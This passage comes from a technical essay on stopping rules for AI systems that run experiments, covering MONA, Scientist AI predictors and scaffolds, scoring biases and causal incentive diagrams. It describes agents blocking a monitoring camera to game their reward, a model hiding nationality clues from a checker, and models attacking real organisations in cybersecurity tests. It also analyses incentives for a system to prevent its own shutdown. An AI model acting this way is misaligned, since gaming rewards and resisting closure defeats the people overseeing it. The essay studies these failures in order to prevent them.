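Farquhar and colleagues found similar effects in larger systems. One of their tests, Camera Dropbox, involves a stopping decision. An agent on a small grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the task as soon as it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole. An agent that plans far enough ahead learns to block the camera with a box so that the task continues and it can score twice. An agent that optimises one step at a time, guided by estimates from a policy that behaves as intended, doesn't learn to block the camera.

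Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the released data from a neural network version of the test. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 percent of cases, while MONA led to none. Heath also replaced the exact estimates of future usefulness with ones from a trained classifier. The best of these agents never cheated but did what the designers wanted only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for the original method. These runs used at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original work, so the agents may have had too little training.

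Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues bears directly on selection by outcomes. A language model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicts it 70 percent of the time. The model learned to hide clues to nationality in the rewritten text under ordinary reinforcement learning, but not under MONA. However, the model hid clues again when the researchers scored each rewritten text by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and checking the result. The model was still optimising only one step, but the score for that step now depended on how the task ended.

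In the most recent evidence, *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that agents operating a computer through text commands gave up too soon when trained with a short horizon and carried on unnecessarily when trained with an excessively long one. Training can therefore shape when a system stops without anyone writing a stopping rule. The agents may just have picked up habits from their training examples, so this isn't evidence of a hidden aim. But the premise that people wrote the rule beforehand doesn't hold for such agents.

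### When a rule is only a procedure

It is fair to call a stopping rule a mere procedure if people fix it in advance, it uses only the data, and nobody selects it for how campaigns end. Even then, a one-step rule encodes a preference about the next experiment, but its designers wrote that preference down, and it doesn't extend to later experiments.

A fixed rule must also fix the price and what counts as one experiment. The preference counted as the funders' because they chose the price. If a program could adjust its own price during the campaign, that reason would no longer hold.

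The rule uses only the data, meaning the recorded results and the probabilities that follow from them for the next experiment. It can't use an estimate of what later experiments will be worth, because that would bring planning back into the score. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing such estimates by safety. Among the safest is an overseer's own forecast of how useful a step will be. The least safe is carrying out the whole task and using the actual result, which is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. They place delegation to a more powerful predictor in between. Such a predictor's forecast that a step will earn a high reward might be correct but leave out that the reward would come from cheating. A scaffold that used a predictor to estimate the long-run value of continuing would run the same risk.

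The condition about selection applies to the predictor as well as the rule. Consequence-invariant training is meant to satisfy it by relying only on a fixed data set and the starting probabilities. This is hard to maintain over many campaigns, because the predictor's forecasts help determine which results exist. Suppose a laboratory scored each version of its predictor on the campaigns that version had guided, and kept the most accurate. It might favour versions whose forecasts ended campaigns before surprising results came in. Scoring every version on the same data would avoid this.

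Selection is also a matter of degree. A manager who raises the price after a wasteful campaign is selecting by outcomes, and no laboratory could avoid that entirely. But choosing the best of four rules applies only 2 bits of selection, while automatically choosing the best of a million applies about 20, which leaves far more room for aims that nobody intended. The AI Scientist's cap of five experiments is only a procedure, unless its developers tried many caps and kept the one that produced the best papers. Cheng and Huan's system is more than a procedure because its training adjusts the choice of experiments to increase the total reward of simulated campaigns. Its designers wrote that reward, but it covers the whole campaign, so the system can favour an experiment for what it makes possible several steps later.

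## The predictor and the program around it

Even if a laboratory fixes its stopping rule in advance, someone might call either the predictor or the whole system an agent. The predictor only returns probabilities. The whole system also includes a scaffold that queries the predictor, orders experiments, stores the results and applies the rule. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be agentic even if the predictor is not.

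The design depends on keeping the predictor separate from the scaffold, the program around it. Training must give the predictor no incentive to influence what happens after it answers, and any choice that depends on outcomes must be made in the scaffold, where people can read it. Stopping decisions make this separation harder to maintain, because they use the predictor's forecasts and also affect which data later predictors learn from.

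### Training without a stake in the outcome

The central requirement is consequence-invariant training. Informally, this means that training may not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying its answers. The requirement covers the training objective, the rule that updates the network and the choice of which saved version to keep. The predictor may still learn to forecast effects, including those of its own answers. For example, training can penalise it for misjudging how likely a campaign is to run over budget, but not for causing the overrun.

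Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition. Take any relabelling σ of the possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves every starting probability. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling and every statement y in context x,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

A training process is consequence-invariant if the relabelling also leaves the probability of each training update unchanged.

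For example, suppose the seedling laboratory will toss a fair coin to decide whether the north or south greenhouse gets any leftover money. Swapping heads and tails, along with everything that follows from them, doesn't change any starting probability. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore give the stain the same chance of turning blue whichever way the coin lands. It can't understate the value of further tests only when the leftover money would go to the north greenhouse.

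The definition gives less protection against a general bias towards short campaigns. Stopping early and carrying on are not interchangeable futures with equal starting probabilities, so there may be no relabelling that swaps them. The informal requirement still forbids rewarding a predictor for short campaigns, and the training objective penalises forecasts that are inaccurate in either direction. The relationship between the informal and formal requirements is still partly an open question, and Bengio and colleagues concede that the formal one is hard to check from behaviour alone.

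The predictor also has no memory of earlier queries, but this helps less in a campaign than with unrelated questions, because the scaffold has to include the earlier readings in each query. A predictor given six readings can infer that it is partway through a series.

The main safety result limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot's safety check has to fail on 100 occasions for each of 100 users. If each check had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all 10,000 failing would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that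 the numbers are illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

A single mistake can end a campaign too early. With the same illustrative odds, the chance that a forecast wrongly dismisses the next experiment is 1 in 100, while the chance of ten wrong forecasts in a row, enough to add ten needless experiments, is 10⁻²⁰. A shared cause, such as a wrong noise level, would make the ten errors far more likely to happen together. Either way, the argument from coordination offers little protection against a premature stop, and the guarantee from Bengio and colleagues excludes harm caused by honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

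### What the scaffold may decide

Every choice made outside the predictor has to follow explicit criteria that people have audited. Bengio and colleagues list acceptable examples, including accuracy on existing data, fixed sets of tests and the predicted probability of harm. A minimum expected information gain isn't on the list, but the list is open-ended, and "stop when the next measurement is expected to yield 0.05 nats or less" is a very explicit criterion.

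Other stopping rules fit less well. A scaffold could stop whenever its predictor forecasts that the laboratory's director would. That instruction is explicit, but it relies on the director's unstated reasons, which might include a wish to publish before a rival. A network trained to estimate continuation values is also hard to audit, because people can read the reward used to train it but can't easily tell what it learned.

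The wording of the scaffold's questions also matters, because the predictor's answer can affect the outcome it predicts. Suppose the seedling laboratory has blamed a fungus after one blue stain, and would withdraw that verdict if a second stain stayed colourless. The scaffold queries the predictor for the probability that the laboratory will withdraw its verdict by tomorrow, and runs the second test if the answer is at least 0.2. If the second stain has a 32 percent chance of staying colourless, an answer of 0.32 is correct because it leads to the test. An answer close to 0 is also correct, because the scaffold then skips the test and the verdict stands.

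Bengio and colleagues write the condition for a self-consistent answer q as

q = Q( y | x, do(answer = q) ),

where "do" means that the predictor treats giving the answer as an action with effects, not as evidence about the past. If several answers meet the condition, the scaffold has to choose between them by an audited criterion, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. In this example, choosing the answer amounts to deciding whether to continue the campaign. If the scaffold instead cancelled the test when the answer was 0.2 or more, no answer would be consistent.

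The predictor can avoid this problem if it is asked how likely a second stain would be to stay colourless if a technician ran one. The correct answer is 0.32 whether or not the test goes ahead. The scaffold can then calculate the expected information gain and weigh it against the cost of the test, so the decision depends on a written rule and not on a choice between two self-fulfilling forecasts.

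### Does the reply about experiments cover stopping?

An appendix in the 2026 paper, "Capability without goal-directedness", addresses the objection that competitive AI systems must run experiments. Bengio and colleagues reply that people or a scaffold can do the acting, and they set conditions for using tools such as databases, simulations and code. Using a tool must reduce the predictor's approximation error on the current question. The result may reach the predictor only as context, and the tool calls must not train it to steer the world. If a learned component chooses the calls, its measure of success should be improvement in the predictor's training objective.

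Running a piece of code meets these conditions because it only brings the predictor closer to the correct probability, whereas a melting-point measurement changes that probability. The conditions therefore suit computation better than experiments. Taken literally, the condition about approximation error would rule out every measurement in the alloy laboratory, which can't be the intention, since the same appendix lets the scaffold gather information under audited criteria.

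Scoring learned components causes a similar problem. The training objective measures how far the predictor is from the correct probabilities given the existing data set, which doesn't include new measurements. A learned stopping component rewarded only for improving this objective would get no reward for collecting new data. If each measurement also carried a penalty, the component would end every campaign before the first measurement. Developers could instead score the component after retraining the predictor on the new data, but it might then do well by collecting results that are easy to fit.

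The reply therefore works when people write the stopping rule and choose its penalty for continuing. It doesn't explain how to train a stopping component without rewarding it for its effects, and Bengio and colleagues say that designing an agent with full use of tools is beyond the scope of their paper. The appendix also doesn't show that a system built this way would keep up with competitors that train the whole system on results.

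### How one campaign shapes the next predictor

In the alloy laboratory, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probabilities of possible next readings, calculates the expected gain from another measurement, and orders the measurement if the gain exceeds its price. After nine measurements, the expected gain no longer exceeds the price, so the scaffold ends the campaign.

The predictor's training data has not changed, because the new readings appeared only as context in the queries. The laboratory can later add them to a larger data set and train a new predictor on it. The laboratory records a reading taken directly from the instrument as a fact. If a technician remarks that the sample looked contaminated, the laboratory records only that the technician said so, and the predictor has to infer whether the sample was contaminated.

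The stopping decision affects how precisely the new predictor can estimate the melting point. With a stopping threshold of 0.05 nats, it learns from nine readings, and the variance of its estimate is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.1 nats, it would have had only four readings, and the variance would be 0.2.

Bengio and colleagues require the data to be neutral, so that the starting probabilities and the data set are "purely epistemic inputs". In particular, nobody should construct the data so that deploying the resulting predictor has a chosen effect. They think such data would be difficult to construct and very unlikely to arise by accident, and they leave deliberate attempts outside their analysis. Their formal model does not allow a predictor's deployed answers to cause the records it trained on, but it does allow an older predictor's answers to have caused them, which permits the loop through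 successive campaigns.

The alloy laboratory's rule doesn't breach this requirement, since it weighs information against cost and ignores what later predictors will do. A company would breach it by ending campaigns whenever another result might lead future predictors to advise against its products. The case is less clear for a full-horizon rule whose horizon extends beyond the next training run. Such a rule could extend a campaign because the extra data would change how a later predictor behaves. Even if the intended change was greater accuracy, the rule would be selecting data for its effects after deployment.

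Data can also become lopsided without anyone intending it. Suppose the predictor wrongly believes that the strong stain turns blue half the time, regardless of what killed the seedlings. The expected gain from the stain is then zero, so the one-step rule never uses it. The next data set contains no results from that stain, and unless other evidence comes in, the next predictor makes the same mistake.

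The opposite mistake, overrating a useless stain, tends to correct itself because the laboratory runs the stain repeatedly. One theory predicts four blue results for every colourless one, and the other predicts the reverse. The results come out about even, so the next predictor can learn that the stain doesn't work. Mistakes that end campaigns early are therefore more likely to persist than mistakes that prolong them, although nothing in the training favours short campaigns.

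Bengio and colleagues also require the data to become more informative as they accumulate, but this might not catch the problem. The requirement covers only what can be learned from observations that have some chance of being made. If the stopping rule makes the chance of a stain test zero, the requirement doesn't cover that test's results. A laboratory could reduce the problem by running one extra test in a randomly chosen 5% of campaigns, whatever the rule recommends. With a penalty of 0.05 nats per test, this would add an average penalty of 0.0025 nats per campaign.

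Critics of the Scientist AI proposal have argued that something equivalent to a persistent goal can arise wherever a system's model of the world doesn't match reality. The neglected stain seems to support this argument, since a laboratory that never uses it might appear to be avoiding it on purpose. But if someone adds a few reliable stain results to the data, the forecasts change and the rule starts ordering the test. Nothing in the system protects the mistaken belief, whereas a system that wanted to avoid the stain might protect it.

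### CARTOGRAPH, a stopping rule outside the model

Shah and Kartik's program, CARTOGRAPH, keeps the stopping rule outside the language model. In a worked example, the language model proposes up to five experiments on how a drug moves through the body and gives a reason for each, but it never decides that the question is closed. CARTOGRAPH scores the proposals, selects one and reports how much of the disagreement between the theories remains unresolved.

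To decide when it is closed, CARTOGRAPH keeps a table of what the experiments so far can show about the quantities on which the theories disagree. Suppose the theories disagree about two quantities, a and b, and the first experiment's result depends only on their sum. Its row in the table is (1, 1). Repeating the experiment adds an identical row, which gives no information about the difference between a and b. An experiment whose result depends on the difference adds the row (1, −1), and the two quantities can then be separated.

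The program measures this with singular values, which show how strongly the experiments respond to each independent combination of the disputed quantities. With two identical rows, the singular values are 2 and 0, and with the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), both are √2. Under the program's threshold rule, the campaign ends when every singular value is above a preset level τ. It also ends if the overall budget runs out first.

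The refuse step compares the results with the predictions of the best-fitting theory. If the misfit exceeds another preset level, the step reports that none of the theories fits, but the campaign continues. In the drug tests, that level was 0.25. The three cases whose true mechanism was missing from the program's theories ended with misfits of 0.260, 0.325 and 0.340, and a control case ended at 0.134. At a level of 0.30, the program would have accepted a wrong theory in the case that ended at 0.260.

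Shah and Kartik also tried using the best-fitting theory's own uncertainty as the warning signal. It gave no warning in any of the four cases, because a theory's predictions can have low uncertainty even when all the available theories are wrong. The same problem could affect Scientist AI, whose formal argument assumes that the predictor considers at least one correct theory. If that assumption fails, a scaffold that relies only on the predictor's uncertainty could stop experimenting when the predictor is confident but wrong, so it needs a separate check of how well the theories fit the data.

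Shah and Kartik tested a version of this check on A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory that makes new materials. They audited 40 claims of success that the laboratory had originally published. A later manual re-analysis had confirmed 36 of them and found 4 inconclusive. For each claim, they combined three measures into a misfit score:

ρ = √( (R/20)² + ((100 − w)/100)² + (u/100)² ),

where R is how badly the proposed structure fits the X-ray measurements, w is the percentage of the sample that is the intended material, and u is the percentage made up by the largest other material. They set the limit at 0.776, the 95th percentile among confirmed successes. For example, a sample with R = 10 that was 50 percent intended material and 40 percent something else would score 0.81, and the check would flag it.

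| Later finding | Claims | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Confirmed | 36 | 4 | 32 |

Flagging eight of the 40 claims at random would catch all four inconclusive ones only about once in 1,300 attempts, so the score carries information. But half of the flagged claims were sound, and only four of the 40 were inconclusive. A simpler score based only on the percentage of intended material that was missing gave the same counts. The limit ranged from about 0.5 to 1.1 when Shah and Kartik resampled the data used to set it. The audit took place after the experiments ended, so it tested which claims to accept, not when to stop.

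The program's main contribution here is the record it leaves. CARTOGRAPH logs the misfit, the limit and every conclusion it withdraws, and anyone who thinks a limit is wrong can change it and run the rule again. The rule is the kind of explicit criterion that Bengio and colleagues want in a scaffold.

### Has the agency only moved?

Moving the stopping decision into the scaffold doesn't remove the decision's goal, and the designers of Scientist AI don't claim that it does. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, place agency in the external scaffold, which receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions. They also treat the boundary of the system as relative, so an examiner can assess the model alone and then together with its scaffold and controls. On this view, the laboratory's AI system can be an agent even if the predictor is not.

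The move still has practical benefits. In the alloy laboratory, the preference for information over money is a single number in the scaffold. Funders can read it and change it without retraining anything. Two laboratories with different prices can also share one honest predictor. If training had taught it to understate gains near one laboratory's price, its forecasts would mislead the other laboratory.

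However, a readable goal can still be harmful. A scaffold that can order thousands of reactions can do the same things whether its goal is in readable code or in a network's weights. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agentic scaffolds outside their argument. The feedback loop they warn about in their original proposal also remains. In their example, though, someone repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do to achieve a goal and carries out the answers, whereas the scaffold in the alloy campaign queries the predictor only about readings. Replacing those queries with "what would an ambitious scientist do next?" would make the campaign much more like the system they warn about.

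Recent incidents illustrate the risk of relying on a model's own judgement to stop, with no stopping rule outside the model. Lu and Bengio describe cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations because a configuration error had connected a supposed simulation to the internet. An older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped after concluding the same. Lu and Bengio attribute failures of this kind to the model's judgement, the scaffold's logic or the lack of an external control. The decisions in these tests concerned safety, however, rather than whether enough information had come in.

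Another objection is that predictors and agents differ only in label. A system trained to classify chess moves by quality would become a player as soon as somebody called its outputs "moves". Similarly, a scaffold could treat the output 0.02 as the probability that another test will change the conclusion, or as an instruction to stop, without any difference inside the predictor.

This is right about labels, but it doesn't show that the predictor was an agent all along. As the causal test showed, an honest forecast stays the same when a programmer reverses the rule that uses it. A system whose training rewarded it for ending campaigns would have a reason to change its output once it learned of the reversal. The difference comes from how training selected the outputs, and it is a matter of degree. Training is more likely to produce an agent if it rewards outcomes in the world, over long periods,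 with frequent feedback. It is therefore much more likely to do so when it rewards a network for the results of year-long campaigns than when it scores a predictor on a fixed data set.

The chess example does identify a harder case. Even an honest answer to "which plan would give the best results?" describes an action chosen for its effects, and a scaffold that simply carries it out will push the world towards those results. A forecast of the next reading doesn't describe such an action. A scaffold therefore leaves more of the decision to the predictor when its query is "should this campaign stop?" than when its query is what the next measurement is likely to show.

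*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* predicts that agents will outperform tools, and stopping rules give this prediction some support. A written rule that looks only one experiment ahead misses experiments that are useful only in combination. A laboratory therefore has a reason to replace the rule with a trained network that plans ahead, even though the network is harder to audit.

A laboratory can plan ahead in a short campaign, such as the drug trial with the sealed record, without training such a network. The scaffold could query the predictor for the probability of each result and then work backwards in ordinary code, where people can inspect both the price and the planning. Long campaigns have too many possible histories for this, so the pressure to use a learned rule is strongest there.

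## Incentives to run a campaign longer or shorter

A network that learns when to stop and a written rule that compares expected scores will both favour whatever campaign length the score rewards. People can therefore create an incentive to prolong or shorten a campaign without meaning to. Some details of a score matter a great deal when the system controls the length, even though they make no difference when the length is fixed.

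### When experiments are free

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that a free observation never lowers the expected utility of the decision that follows it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof as a comparison between looking first and choosing at once:

Σ_k max_j Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij ≥ max_j Σ_k Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij.

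The H_i are the theories, the E_k are the possible results, and u_ij is the utility of act j if theory i is true. On the left, the decision-maker picks the best act after seeing the result, while on the right they pick one act for all results. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who has seen the result can still choose the act they would have chosen without it.

Take the grower who must treat the next tray of seedlings with fungicide or minerals. Before any test, the strong stain and the true cause can combine in four ways, with these probabilities:

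| Result | Fungus | Minerals | Best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.4 | 0.1 | Fungicide, saving the tray with probability 0.4 |
| Colourless | 0.1 | 0.4 | Minerals, saving the tray with probability 0.4 |

Testing first raises the probability of saving the tray from 0.5 to 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Testing gains nothing if the same act is among the best whatever the result. After one blue stain, for example, a second stain alone could not improve the grower's chances beyond what fungicide already offered.

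Leonard Savage had already proved a version of Good's result in 1954, and in 1986 Brian Skyrms found another in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Torsell adds a third forerunner, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who asked why people prefer probabilities based on more data.

*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, examines the theorem's conditions. An observation is "free" only if it uses no money or time and forgoes no other opportunities. It also must not affect the events on which the decision's success depends, so the theorem wouldn't cover a stain test that damaged the seedlings the grower hoped to save.

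Ahmed and Salow also describe a case where looking does harm. An unmarked clock has one hand, which may point in any of 60 directions. An observer can judge its position only to within one step. If the hand points to 52, a glance shows that it points to 51, 52 or 53. Two of those are odd, so the evidence favours "odd" although 52 is even. A bet on either odd or even costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. The observer would buy neither bet without looking, but always buys the losing one after looking.

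The example relies on the disputed idea that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence they received. A melting-point instrument that records a number largely avoids the problem, since the predictor can use the reading itself as evidence.

In an ordinary campaign, a system that seeks information and faces no penalty for experiments has no reason to stop. With a small penalty of c nats per measurement, the alloy campaign ends after about 1/(2c) − 1 measurements. A penalty of 0.05 nats gives 9 measurements and a penalty of 0.005 gives 99, so dividing the penalty by ten makes the campaign eleven times as long. If a programmer meant 0.05 nats but the program read the value as bits, the laboratory would take 13 measurements instead of 9.

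The price also has to cover more than materials. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists safety and opportunity cost among the factors that should influence stopping, and points out that someone still has to specify a Bayesian stopping rule's utility function. If the people who set the price leave out the instrument's value to other laboratories, the rule will run the campaign too long, even if its forecasts are accurate.

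### A constant in the score

Developers often score a forecasting system by its loss, which grows with the error. Suppose a system forecasts the result of each round in a campaign, and the system, or a rule trained with it, decides how many rounds to run. Suppose its average loss is 0.2. With squared error, that is about what a well-calibrated system would get from forecasts of 72 percent.

Suppose the average loss is 0.2 per round. If each round scores minus the loss, n rounds earn −0.2n in total, so the best number of rounds is zero. If each round scores one minus the loss, the same forecasts earn 0.8n, so the best number is as many as possible.

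When the length is fixed, both scores compare forecasters in the same way. Over ten rounds, a forecaster with a loss of 0.2 per round gets −2 under one score and 8 under the other. A worse forecaster, with a loss of 0.3 per round, gets −3 and 7. The better forecaster is one point ahead under both scores, so a developer who tests forecasters only on campaigns of equal length cannot notice that the choice of score matters.

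More generally, if each round scores a − L, where a is the constant and L is the loss, another round is worth running for its own sake when its expected loss is below a. The constant adds a fixed reward for each experiment.

The scoring rule can keep a campaign going after its question has been answered. Suppose a system scores 0.2 minus the squared error for forecasting each strong stain on the dead seedlings. Its expected squared error is 0.25 on the first stain, 0.218 on the second, 0.202 on the third and 0.190 on the fourth, and then falls towards 0.16, which is due to the stain's own unreliability. A one-step rule would stop before the first stain, because its expected score is −0.05. A full-horizon rule with a limit of 100 stains would accept a total expected score of about −0.07 over the first three, because later stains add up to 0.04 each. It would go on staining long after the cause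 was practically certain, since well-understood stains are the easiest to forecast.

Reinforcement learning researchers have met the same problem in practice. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) studies a method that trains a learner to imitate an expert. A second network scores how closely the learner's behaviour resembles the expert's, and the learner's reward is calculated from this score, D, which lies between 0 and 1. One common choice of reward is log D, which is never positive. A learner with this reward tends to end each episode as soon as possible, which the paper calls termination bias. If the reward is always positive, the learner tends to avoid ending the episode, which the paper calls survival bias. Both biases arise because the software implicitly gives the final state a reward of zero, which is better than a stream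 of negative rewards but worse than a stream of positive ones.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, isolates the effect in a world with three states. The learner can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that wrongly assigns negative rewards to everything will end the episode early, so it does well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version. A laboratory that tested a stopping system only on campaigns that ought to be short could likewise mistake a bias toward stopping for good judgment.

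One remedy is to learn a reward for the final state as well. *Addressing reward bias* notes that this removes the bias towards ending or prolonging an episode, but has trouble when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. This applies to a campaign, which may end because the results answered the question, the money ran out, or somebody gave up.

Training on a fixed data set avoids this incentive because the number of records doesn't depend on the predictor's answers. Adding a constant to every record's score therefore doesn't change which predictor scores best. The incentive appears when a developer rewards a system for its total score over campaigns that the system can lengthen or shorten.

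### An average score and the coin game

Scoring a campaign by its average per round also removes the effect of the constant, because the constant then adds the same amount to the score however long the campaign runs. But an average creates an incentive to stop when results so far have been lucky.

Suppose a forecaster predicts the tosses of a fair coin and is scored on the proportion it gets right. If the number of tosses is fixed beforehand, its expected score is 0.5. If it can choose to stop after any toss, its expected score can reach about 0.79.

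Mathematicians call this the Chow–Robbins game, usually with the proportion of heads as the payoff. According to *Exact Solution to the Chow-Robbins Game for almost all n* (2022), Breiman seems to have posed it first, in 1964, in connection with tests of extrasensory perception. A supposed psychic who guesses cards and can stop at any time is in the same position as the forecaster.

A simple rule achieves nearly all of the possible gain. The forecaster stops the first time right calls outnumber wrong ones. Propp (2026), in *Estimating $\pi$ with a Coin*, calculates the expected score in three steps:

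1. The first lead can come only after an odd number of calls, 2k + 1, of which k + 1 are right.
2. The number of sequences that first take the lead at that point is the Catalan number C(2k, k) / (k + 1), where C(2k, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 2k. Each sequence has probability 1 / 2^(2k+1).
3. The score is then (k + 1) / (2k + 1).

Multiplying the probability by the score cancels the factor k + 1, so the expected score is

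½ Σ C(2k, k) / ( 4^k (2k + 1) ) = ½ arcsin(1) = π/4 ≈ 0.785,

with the sum running over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The sum is the standard series for the arcsine function, taken at 1. Its first term comes from the forecaster who is right at once, which has probability ½ and scores 1. The next comes from wrong, right, right, which has probability ⅛ and scores ⅔. When Matt Parker applied the rule to 10,000 recorded coin flips, he got an average equivalent to 0.807, about as close as Propp's error estimate would suggest.

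Holding out for a bigger lead does worse. A forecaster who always waits until right calls are two ahead expects only ln 2, or 0.693. The best rule requires a lead that depends on the number of calls so far, and Häggström and Wästlund (2012), in *Rigorous computer analysis of the Chow-Robbins game*, worked out when to stop for most positions in the first 1,000 tosses:

| Lead | Last position at which to stop | First position at which to continue |
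|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 right, 0 wrong | 2 right, 1 wrong |
| 2 | 5 right, 3 wrong | 6 right, 4 wrong |
| 3 | 9 right, 6 wrong | 10 right, 7 wrong |
| 10 | 82 right, 72 wrong | 83 right, 73 wrong |

The best rule's expected score lies between 0.792953 and 0.792956, less than 0.01 above the expected score from stopping at the first lead. The best rule is hard to find because the game has no last toss from which to work backwards. Häggström and Wästlund worked backwards from positions up to ten million tosses ahead. For a lower limit on the value of each of those positions, they assumed that the forecaster would get the proportion right so far or one half, whichever was greater. For an upper limit, they used an upper bound on what a forecaster who could see every future toss would get. Stopping is right if the upper limit on the value of continuing is no higher than the present score. With 16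 right and 12 wrong, even looking a million tosses ahead didn't settle whether to stop. *On the Sn/n-Problem* (2019) later showed that stopping is right in all seven positions they had left open.

The forecaster in this game has no skill, yet by this measure it looks better than one with a true accuracy of 75 percent over a fixed number of calls. Even with a limit of three calls, the best stopping rule gives it an expected score of two thirds. Without a limit, about 8 percent of forecasters who wait for a first lead are still waiting after 100 calls.

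A laboratory that rewards a system for its average accuracy in each campaign gives it a reason to end campaigns after lucky forecasts and prolong them after unlucky ones. In the coin game, pooling the forecasts from many campaigns before taking the average removes this advantage and returns the proportion of correct forecasts to one half, because the lucky campaigns are short and contribute fewer forecasts than the long, unlucky ones. The timing inflates only the score here, and whether it can also bias the conclusion about the question under study is a separate problem.

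### Tracing the path from choice to score

All of these incentives run through the effects of the stopping choice, and a causal diagram makes the route visible. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use diagrams with a decision, a score and the variables in between, where each arrow means that one thing affects another. For the alloy laboratory, the diagram has two routes:

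stopping choice → data collected → remaining uncertainty → score

stopping choice → money spent → score

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive as an incentive to influence some variable X because doing so affects the score. To test for one, imagine changing X alone to what it would have been under another decision d, while everything else stays as it is under the best policy. There is an incentive on X if, for every best policy, this changes the expected score:

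E[ score with X as it would be under d ] ≠ E[ score ].

Suppose the laboratory has taken six measurements and a one-step rule is deciding whether to take a seventh. The seventh would reduce uncertainty by 0.067 nats, and the rule subtracts 0.05 for taking it, so the net gain is 0.017. If the laboratory took the measurement but its uncertainty didn't change, the net gain would be −0.05. This difference means there is an instrumental control incentive on the remaining uncertainty.

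Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the score. The rare metal that another laboratory needs has no arrow to the score, so there is no incentive to use it up. A diagram shows whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and its accuracy depends on the analyst's knowledge of what affects what.

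An incentive also doesn't show what a system is aiming at. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates the two by defining intention in terms of an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas a control incentive concerns what the best policies would gain or lose. The fixed budget of nine belongs in the same diagram as the full-horizon rule, and the same incentive exists there, but the budget doesn't respond to it.

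The diagram for a predictor differs because it has no arrow from the newly collected data to the training score. The predictor's answers can affect when the campaign stops, and therefore what data the laboratory collects. But under consequence-invariant training, the score depends only on those answers and a fixed data set, so the predictor has no control incentive on the new data. Scoring predictors on the campaigns they had guided would add the missing arrow.

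A redesign in *Agent Incentives* suggests how to train a separate stopping component more safely. In the paper's example, a program recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts affect users' opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the program has an incentive to change opinions. Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive by rewarding the program for the clicks a separately trained model predicts, rather than actual clicks. The program still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks.

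A laboratory could likewise reward the stopping component for information gains calculated by a fixed predictor rather than for the campaign's real results. The component would then have no incentive to influence those results, though it would still favour campaigns with high predicted gains. Everitt and colleagues add that the click model must describe the user as they were before earlier posts changed them. Similarly, the predictor shouldn't learn from data that the component has shaped. This approach would help with a problem that Bengio and colleagues left open, how to train a stopping component without rewarding it for its effects, but any errors in the predictor's forecasts would carry over into the rewards.

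### Preferring to continue and staying able to continue

People worry about systems that prefer to continue mainly because such systems might stop others from switching them off. A system that prefers to run another experiment will act to keep that option open only if its actions can affect whether it continues and its score includes the value of later experiments.

Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has value of control if the system would score higher by setting it, whether or not the system can. Before the campaign is complete, the laboratory's permission to continue has value of control for a full-horizon rule. But if the rule's only outputs are "stop" and "continue", and neither affects that permission, the rule has no instrumental control incentive on it.

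In the drug trial with the sealed record, each test has a penalty of 0.2 bits and the two tests together provide one bit. The value of being able to continue is the amount by which the best continuation beats stopping now, or zero if nothing does:

| | One-step rule | Full-horizon rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before test A | 0 bits | 0.6 bits |
| After test A | 0.8 bits | 0.8 bits |

Before test A, the one-step rule stops anyway, so the option to continue has no value under it. After test A, only one useful experiment remains, so the option has the same value under both rules. Under the full-horizon rule, that value is higher than it was before test A, because the penalty for test A has already been incurred. A system can therefore have more reason to continue partway through a campaign than at the start.

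Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the clinic will close the trial between the tests. Before test A, the full-horizon rule's expected total falls from 0.6 to

−0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.36 bits.

If the system could also prevent the closure, it would gain by doing so whenever the penalty for this was below 0.24 bits. The one-step rule would still stop and incur no penalty. After test A, however, the one-step rule would also prevent the closure, as long as the penalty for doing so counted as part of the next test's penalty. A system that looks only one step ahead therefore has an incentive to protect only the options that its next experiment uses.

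The clinic could remove the incentive by adding 0.8 bits to the system's score whenever people close the trial after test A. The system would then expect the same score whether or not they closed it. But it would also run test A when closure was certain, wasting 0.2 bits of effort on a record that nobody could use. Restricting the system's actions to "stop" and "continue" avoids both problems.

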